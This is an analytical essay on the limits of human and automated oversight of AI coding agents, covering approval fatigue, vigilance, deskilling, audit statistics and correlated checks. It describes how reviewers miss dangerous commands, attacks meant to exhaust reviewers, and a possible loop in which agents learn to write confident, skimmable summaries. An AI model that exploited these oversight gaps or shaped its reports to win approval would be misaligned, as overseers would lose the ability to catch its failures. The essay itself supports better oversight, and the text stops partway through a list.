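Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and many also take steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run any program it is given. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched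 off entirely.

A prompt that never appears can't help anyone, however careful they are. Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous commands they see, but works with the prompts off in a quarter of sessions. If the danger is the same in every session, the reviewer catches

0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

or about 68% of them. A company that measured only the sessions with prompts would still report 90%.

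*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command (some reports involved both). Such reports can't give a failure rate, but they suggest that laziness isn't the only reason users switch off the prompts. Some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session, and many were hardly worth reading. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

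Software can make this worse by treating a tired person's approvals as a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A "don't ask again" button that appears after the tenth approval may therefore lead a tired reviewer to grant permanent permission.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how approvals by tired reviewers could also do lasting damage. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users object. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts this as a success, later versions may learn to write more summaries that are easy to skim and approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. Attackers might also exploit fatigue.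 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they stop checking.

### A game with many more threats

People do much better when they expect trouble. Alex Wauters, a software developer, published a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. They lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed.

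The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat. Players missed 11.7% of the openly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of the commands that read passwords or keys the agent had no legitimate reason to read. The command they missed most often ran a script with the harmless-sounding name "analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

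Some of the players' success came from blocking too much. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players also blocked a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. In a real job, a reviewer who blocked routine commands that often would regularly delay colleagues, and they would complain.

The game and the experiment used different people and commands, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any single cause. But it seems unlikely that most professional testers couldn't recognise a clearly dangerous command, given that game players spotted nearly nine in ten of the blatant ones. More likely, many of the testers weren't looking for one. The players knew there were threats to find, and they kept finding them because about 34% of the commands in the game were threats. Wauters points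 out that threats are rare in day-to-day work.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied this problem in tasks such as screening luggage. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing there", and they give up each search sooner.

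Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, usually finds that people detect less as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, according to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The paper also describes a related pattern in people who monitor automated systems, which is that they check a system less as it fails less often. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about everyday use of AI, and one of them described doing this. Once it was clear that the system was doing a good job, this person decided to "offload this" and "let it do it".

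Rarity also changes what it makes sense for a reviewer to do, even one who is wide awake. Suppose that an engineer stops 90% of dangerous commands and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Among 100 commands in the game, about 34 would be dangerous:

dangerous commands stopped: 34 × 0.9 ≈ 31

harmless commands stopped: 66 × 0.05 ≈ 3

Nine out of ten stops would be right. Now suppose that the company's agent runs 2,000 commands a day and only one of them is dangerous:

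dangerous commands stopped: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

harmless commands stopped: 1,999 × 0.05 ≈ 100

Fewer than one in a hundred of the commands the engineer stops would be dangerous. An engineer who is wrong that often will soon start letting doubtful commands through, and colleagues waiting for their work will encourage this. The engineer then stops fewer harmless commands, but also fewer dangerous ones. Rest won't fix this, because it has little to do with tiredness.

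A recent failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects caused a visible failure, while others silently passed the available checks. Participants were often confident when they missed the silent ones. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the difference is uncertain because the numbers are small, but it would be unwise to assume that last month's incident is still keeping reviewers alert.

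### What happens to skill

An attentive reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a failure, and Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose this knowledge when a machine does the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctors used it for some procedures but not others, depending on the date.

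Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the AI tool arrived. According to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The percentages are shares of all procedures, not of patients who had adenomas, since nobody knows how many patients had one. But if the patients in both periods were similar, the fall of about a fifth means the doctors were missing more adenomas.

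The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The study did not assign any doctors to a comparison group that never used AI. It also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and it had too few procedures to follow each doctor separately. The average number of adenomas per procedure also fell, but the drop could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. However, the result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The detection figure should therefore have risen slightly if nothing else had changed.

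Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the tool. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

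| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could have missed modest effects, partly because some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

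The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but got out of the habit of searching the whole picture for themselves. This is only mildly reassuring for a company that uses agents, because its reviewers keep working with the AI, as the Polish doctors did.

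Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and gradually lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

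That reply shows why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that the overseer's skill declines. The colonoscopy studies test the decline more directly, but their results conflict. One reason to worry more about the engineer in the database example than about the Polish doctors is that the doctors still did colonoscopies unaided whenever the date required it, while the engineer hardly writes commands any more. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" for the same reason. Nobody should estimate this loss without measuring it, and that includes assuming that it is zero.

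### The case of breast screening

Breast screening is the best counterexample to this pessimism. AI has helped radiologists find more cancers, even though they read thousands of images a year and few of the women screened have cancer.

In the standard Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. A large trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% of healthy women in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, compared with 93 in the other group, although that difference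 could be due to chance.

The radiologists also did 44.3% fewer readings in the first 80,000 women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

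The sorting reduces the problem of rarity. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If radiologists find about six cancers in 1,000 women, then roughly five of them are among the 100 women with the highest score:

highest score: about 5.3 cancers in 100 women, or 1 in 19

all other scores: about 0.7 cancers in 900 women, or 1 in 1,300

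So a radiologist working through the high-risk list can expect to find a cancer fairly often. But cancers in the other list are even rarer than before, and only one person looks for them.

But sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists without AI also caught nearly three quarters of the cancers, at a rate of about seven in 1,000 women. Their job differs from approving commands in several other ways:

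| | Reading mammograms | Approving an agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| What the person looks for | Signs of one disease | Any harm the command could do |
| Where the evidence is | In the images | Often in a script or setting that the prompt does not show |
| Experience of real failures | Regular | Almost none |
| What the person is there to do | Read images | Finish a project, with interruptions |
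| What happens in a case of doubt | Two radiologists discuss it | The person's own work has to wait |

Experience of real failures seems especially important. Twelve of the 16 radiologists in the trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year. At five or six detected cancers per 1,000 women, each of them would see at least 25 to 30 cancers a year. They can also learn which of their suspicions were right from further tests on the women they recall. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read the examinations that nobody else would check. By contrast, an engineer might approve commands for years without seeing one that would have destroyed something.

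The form of the AI's help may also matter. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) observes that a mark on an image directs a radiologist to a place they can easily inspect, whereas checking a written diagnosis requires a doctor to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, an older AI model. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that the doctors gained so little because written diagnoses take so much work to check, but the trial didn't test this.

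The Swedish result is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in Denmark and Germany. But the Swedish study didn't measure how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. These figures are rough because the researchers had filled the test with more errors than readers normally meet. AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. The overall gain matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool, but the lower detection rate matters more to anyone relying on radiologists as a safeguard against the tool's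 failures.

### Asking people less often

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to send people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a system can become less safe by asking a person about more actions, because every request uses up some of their attention. The figures from Anthropic's testers can illustrate this. Suppose that an agent attempts ten dangerous commands. One gate asks about 500 commands, including all ten, and a reviewer who has long since tired catches 5% of them. A stricter filter asks about only 40 commands, which include eight of the ten, and a fresher reviewer catches 17%:

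500 requests: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 caught

40 requests: 8 × 0.17 ≈ 1.4 caught

The reviewer catches nearly three times as many dangerous commands when there are fewer requests to review, even though two of the ten never reach the reviewer. More than eight of the ten still get through, which is a terrible result for either gate.

In an experiment with ordinary users, sending them fewer approval requests did not help them block more of the actions they had not asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. In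 another group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten. This group blocked 53.9%.

The people with fewer requests did spend longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8, though the remaining requests were probably harder. The comparison isn't a good test of fatigue, because 18 requests in a few minutes would hardly tire anyone and the unwanted actions weren't rare. Still, the result suggests that people with more time for each request won't necessarily refuse more of the bad ones.

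A third group in Yan's study wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action case by case. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's study can't confirm that.

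When the engineer would otherwise get hundreds of requests a day, the company therefore has to send fewer and choose the right ones. In its response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued for asking people only about high-impact or uncertain actions. The database company's gate on irreversible commands follows the same principle. It would also help if those requests looked different from the routine prompts the engineer has learned to click through.

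### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but they did not test these measures on people who oversee agents. Breaks have the best support, since decades of vigilance research have found that detection declines during a long watch. Breaks also cost little, but they can only restore reviewers to their early performance, which was about 17% for Anthropic's testers.

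Rotation may not be enough to preserve reviewers' skill. The Polish doctors were already alternating between procedures with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused the decline, merely mixing the two kinds of work doesn't prevent it. Rotation might still help with boredom.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* calls for regular practice without AI, and compares it with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The argument is reasonable, but the article offers no trial in which such practice improved oversight. The colonoscopy results suggest that working without AI also helps reveal a decline in skill. Researchers could detect the decline in Poland only because the doctors still did some procedures unaided. A company whose engineers never work without the agent has no way to notice that their skills are declining.

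The practice should resemble the decisions the reviewer will have to make. For the engineer in the database example, a good exercise would be to write deletion commands on the test copy, predict how many records each will remove, and compare the predictions with the results. Writing a few routine queries by hand would probably do little good. Restoring a table from a backup would also be useful, since the engineer may one day have to do it in a hurry.

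Practice of this kind maintains reviewers' knowledge, but dangerous commands remain just as rare at the approval gate. Seeded tests, which are harmless planted failures, could give reviewers more to find. Dissanayake and colleagues' result suggests that one test a quarter would be far too few to keep reviewers alert.

### Time to review properly

People repeatedly cite time pressure when explaining why they stopped checking. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that they are "more mindless" when rushing, because they just need to get the work done. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how much practitioners check depends on time pressure, risk and trust. In Wauters's game, players missed more threats towards the end of a run, though this might have been tiredness, a last-minute rush for points, or both.

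This evidence is mostly self-reported, and none of these studies compared reviewers with and without protected time. Yan's participants spent longer on each request without blocking more. The case for protected time therefore rests partly on how long checks take. In three minutes, a reviewer can look up which database a command will reach, but ten seconds is too short. Whether reviewers use the three minutes well depends on the evidence on the screen and on what they know.

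Protected time works better if reviewing is the person's main task during that time. The Swedish radiologists read mammograms in dedicated sessions, whereas a developer who gets an approval prompt is usually in the middle of something else and wants the agent to finish because it is doing their work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review an action they stand to benefit from. They also recommend removing output targets that penalize careful checking. Engineers who have been ordered to double their output are likely to approve actions quickly.

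At the database company, an engineer who didn't assign the agent's task might review the day's 16 or so irreversible commands in two sessions of about 25 minutes. Urgent requests would go to whoever is on duty. The reviewing engineer would also spend half a day every fortnight working on the test copy without the agent. These measures don't guarantee a good detection rate, so the company would still have to measure it.

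Meanwhile, the company could easily monitor one warning sign that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same. If the engineer's average review time drops from three minutes to twenty seconds, the company should find out why before it counts those approvals as checks. It also shouldn't set a minimum time, because people can easily leave a prompt open for three minutes while they answer email.

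## Calculating how many failures will be missed

Some failures will get through however well a company chooses its checks and looks after its reviewers. The company can roughly estimate how many from how often the agent fails, how much of the agent's work people review, and how often a reviewer catches a real failure. Many companies have never measured the last of these, but the estimate is still worth making with a guess, because it shows how much the result depends on the guess. In the worked examples, figures without a source are illustrations.

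### What an audit sample can find

Suppose an auditor at the database company reads a random 5% of the agent's actions and recognises half of the failures among them. The auditor catches a given failure only if it is in the sample and the auditor recognises it. If s is the share of actions reviewed and d is the detection rate, then

chance of catching one particular failure = s × d = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

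and the failure escapes 39 times out of 40. If there are k failures, each independent of the others, the chance that they all escape is (1 − sd)^k. So

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − sd)^k

| Failures (k) | Chance that the audit catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 92% |

An audit like this is good for finding recurring faults. If the agent puts the wrong tax rate on 100 invoices, the auditor will probably come across one of them, and the company can then look for the rest. But the audit is nearly useless against a single disaster. If an agent deletes 4,000 invoices with one command, that adds only one to k, because k is the number of failures regardless of how much damage they do.

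Even a recurring fault can do a lot of harm before it is caught. On average, it will have occurred 1/(sd) = 40 times by then. At four times a day, that takes ten days, and the company can recover deleted invoices for only seven.

The formula also treats every failure as a fresh chance for the auditor. That is too generous if the 50% is really an average over fault types, half of which the auditor always recognises and half never. For a fault that occurs 100 times, the two possibilities give very different results:

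even chance each time: 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 0.92

half of the types always, half never: 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.05)^100] ≈ 0.50

In the second case, reading more of the log would hardly help, because the auditor would keep missing the same fault. Someone with different knowledge might catch it at once.

The company can also get more from the same amount of reading by sampling some commands at a higher rate than others. Instead of reading a random 100 of the 2,000 daily commands (a 5% sample), the auditor could read all 16 irreversible commands and a random 84 of the rest. The chance of catching a single bad deletion would rise from 2.5% to 50%, while the chance of catching any other single failure would fall only from 2.5% to about 2.1%.

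### What a clean record proves

Managers often justify relaxing a check by saying that nothing has gone wrong so far. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases people have reviewed and how well they reviewed them.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

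(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also warns that finding no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

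The detection rate can represent that thoroughness. If reviewers catch only a share d of the failures in front of them, they find failures at a rate of p × d instead of p, and the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

The engineer at the database company approves about 16 irreversible commands a day, or 4,000 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose that a year passes and nobody finds a bad one:

| Detection rate | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad commands a year at that rate |
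|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.075% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.15% | 6 |
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | 0.55% | 22 |

The last column is simply 3/d, whatever the length of the record. A longer record lowers the possible failure *rate*, but an inattentive reviewer's clean record is always compatible with about 22 failures that nobody noticed. (If customers would complain about missing invoices, the company can use a higher d, because it then has two ways of finding out.)

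Finding some failures does not solve the problem of an unknown detection rate. Suppose that auditors flag 3% of the actions they read. Some flags will be mistakes, so if q is the share flagged and f is the false-alarm rate, the true failure rate is

p = (q − f)/(d − f)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true failure rate is about 2.2% if auditors catch 90% of failures and about 4.1% if they catch half. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, every flag could be a mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs, argues more generally that one human judgement per output usually can't establish a system's true accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are. The paper suggests having several people judge the same output, or asking an expert to settle disagreements, and counting the extra cost.

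### Utah's prescribing pilot

In autumn 2026, Utah let an AI system from a company called Nolla Health begin issuing acne prescriptions to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which human review loosens in three stages. The rule of three gives an idea of what a clean record at each stage would prove:

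| Stage | Human review | Upper bound if physicians catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% | 6% |
| Up to the 500th patient | The system prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| After that | A physician reviews a sample every week | Depends on the number reviewed | Depends on the number reviewed |

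If the 500 patients in the second stage are in addition to the first 100, the bounds in the second row fall to 0.5% and 1%.

Even if the system has a perfect record over 100 patients when it starts to prescribe by itself, it could still give a bad prescription to 3% of patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad prescription can do. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne, so most of its mistakes would presumably mean a few weeks with the wrong cream. A record of 100 patients would be far too short if the system could prescribe a medicine that could kill.

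Nor would 500 patients rule out rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction that the system should have foreseen, the chance of seeing none among 500 would be

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The pilot's restriction to low-risk treatments therefore protects patients from severe harm much better than the number of reviews does.

Perfect agreement between physicians and the system could be a bad sign. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure is close to 96%, physicians should disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance that they agree with all 100 is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. Agreement on all 100 could mean either that the system is better than 96% or that the physicians have stopped reading closely. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two good doctors may prefer different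 creams.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Finding no errors in the first 250 would, at best, put the failure rate for that class below about 1.2%. If Nolla Health's weekly samples also covered 10% of prescriptions and its physicians caught half of the errors they read, they would have a 5% chance of catching any given bad prescription and a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten.

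Evidence also accumulates more slowly when physicians review only some patients. To halve the bound from 0.6% to 0.3%, they would have to review another 500 patients without finding an error. If they review 10% of patients, the system would have to treat 5,000 more before they had reviewed those 500.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and is not a state endorsement. It allows the company to give data to state-vetted auditors for statistical validation. Those auditors could calculate these bounds, but the bounds would be much more informative if somebody had also measured how many errors the reviewing physicians catch.

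### Why most alarms are false

A check that covers every action avoids the gaps of sampling, but it has a different problem when failures are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. An automated check flags 89% of harmful actions, which is the rate Anthropic measured for its own check on dangerous commands. It also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the result would be:

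| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,088 | 989,912 | 1,000,000 |

Only 89 of the 10,088 alarms are true, or about one in 113. In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful,

share of alarms that are true = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Rarity is to blame here too, as it was for the engineer who stopped about a hundred harmless commands for every dangerous one.

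Changing one figure at a time shows what matters:

| Change | Alarms for each true one |
|---|---|
| None | 113 |
| The check catches every harmful action | 101 |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 12 |
| Harmful actions become ten times as common | 12 |

A lower false-alarm rate would make the alarms more trustworthy, whereas even a perfect detection rate would hardly help. But the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the check less sensitive, which makes it miss more failures. A company should ask for both rates when somebody offers it a detector, and should estimate how rare the failure is in its own work.

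Alarms can still be well worth investigating when only one in 113 is correct. If the engineer takes three minutes to check each alarm, finding a harmful command takes less than six hours on average. Without the filter, the engineer would have to read an average of 10,000 commands for each harmful one, which would take 500 hours at the same speed.

However, this holds only if the engineer investigates the 113th alarm as carefully as the first. With 2,000 commands a day, the check would raise about 20 alarms a day, with a true one roughly every five or six days. If the engineer has by then started to dismiss half of the true alarms, the check and the engineer together catch only 0.89 × 0.5 ≈ 45% of harmful commands. An approval screen that displays "89% detection" would then show nearly twice the actual rate.

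### What a second check adds

Safety plans often multiply the miss rates of several checks to estimate how many failures will escape all of them. If one check misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. This is correct only if failures that escape the first check are no harder than average for the second to catch.

The experiment in which Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into each of 1,053 testers' sessions provides a rare opportunity to test this, because Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 937 and the testers stopped 143. Those numbers add up to more than 1,053, so some commands must be in both groups. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

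stopped by both: 937 − 800 = 137 (and 143 − 6 = 137)

stopped by at least one: 800 + 6 + 137 = 943

stopped by neither: 1,053 − 943 = 110

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone misses 116 commands. Adding a person who can also stop a command reduces this to 110, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the check to a company that has only people brings a much larger reduction, from 910 misses to 110.

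If the two had been independent, people would have approved the same share of the 116 commands that the check missed as of all the others:

expected misses by both = 116 × 910/1,053 ≈ 100

So people should have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught only 6. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Perhaps some commands look harmless to both people and software, though the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

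The shortfall of ten commands is small because the testers caught so few of any kind. With better checks, the same mistake matters much more. Suppose that a plan has three checks, each of which catches 90% of failures. If they are independent, one failure in 1,000 escapes all three. But suppose that 5% of failures leave no sign that any of the three could see. Each check can still catch 90% overall if it misses about 5.3% of the visible failures:

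0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 0.05

About one failure in 20 then escapes, 50 times the rate predicted in the plan, even though each check performs exactly as planned. A fourth check would catch almost none of these failures unless it used different evidence.

It also matters whether the person can overrule the automated check. The figure of 943 applies when either of them can stop a command. Suppose instead that a command goes ahead whenever a person approves it, even if the check has objected. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop only 143 commands, and the check would add nothing. If they saw only the commands that the check had flagged, the number would fall to 137. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test that, and a plan shouldn't assume that the check's detection rate will hold when a person can dismiss its alarms.

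Every extra check also adds false alarms and work. The database company's agent runs about 500,000 commands a year. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, there are 50 of them. With the miss rates from the experiment,

check alone: 50 × 116/1,053 ≈ 5.5 missed a year

check and person: 50 × 110/1,053 ≈ 5.2 missed a year

At 30 seconds a command, people would spend over 4,000 hours a year to stop one additional dangerous command every three or four years. A reviewer might do much better than the testers did, but even a perfect one would stop only five or six more a year.

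### How much work a person has to review

The company can also use an automated system's confidence scores to choose which answers a person reviews. It accepts the answers with high scores and sends the others to a reviewer. With this method, two equally accurate systems often need different amounts of review.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Using half of the cases, the researchers chose a confidence threshold below which answers would go to a clinician, aiming to bring the final results to a required reliability. They then tested the threshold on the other half.

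Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose the more accurate model would therefore have needed about a third more clinician review.

A short formula explains the difference. If r is the share of answers reviewed, a is the accuracy of the answers nobody reviews, and h is the share of reviewed answers that end up right, then

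reliability = (1 − r) × a + r × h

No clinicians took part, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. The reliability they report for each combination implies these values of a:

GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.78 + 0.392 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83

Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86

Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right more often, even though there were more of them, because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. If a hospital had picked answers for review at random, the accuracy of the unreviewed answers (a) would have equalled each system's overall accuracy, and the two systems would have needed almost exactly the same amount of review.

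Both combinations ended up well above the 76% target. The researchers had aimed five points higher when choosing the confidence level, and they also required the lower bound of the reliability estimate to exceed the target. This second requirement mattered for another system, GLM-5.2. With only 10.9% of its answers going to review, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, so the evidence did not support the claim that it reached 76%.

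Comparing systems at a single reliability target can be misleading. Some systems gave only a few confidence values, so the share of answers sent for review could change only in large jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of answers and MiniMax 33.9%, because the nearest available setting for Qwen gave much more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and needed a person to review every answer. A company should therefore compare systems at several targets, on its own cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, also found through simulations that the value of extra review depends on how a system's confidence scores are distributed, and that beyond some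 point more review brings little benefit.

The assumed skill of the reviewers matters at least as much as the choice of system. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation with other values:

| Reviewed answers that end up right | GPT-5.4: share to review | Sonnet 5: share to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems need nearly the same amount of review. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, more than two thirds of GPT-5.4's answers need review. Reviewers' true accuracy could be lower than a general test of clinicians suggests, because the answers a system is unsure about are probably also harder for people. More reviewing might also make the reviewers less careful, which would further increase the amount of review the hospital needs.

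## Using automated checks alongside people

Software can check every one of the 2,000 commands that the database company's agent runs in a day without getting tired. If it checks each command before it runs, it can also stop a deletion that would take two seconds. Several coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can therefore send most approval requests to an AI model instead of a person. People still have to decide what the model may approve and find out what it misses.

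### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles each action that the agent proposes:

1. Claude Code compares the action with rules that people have written. A matching rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
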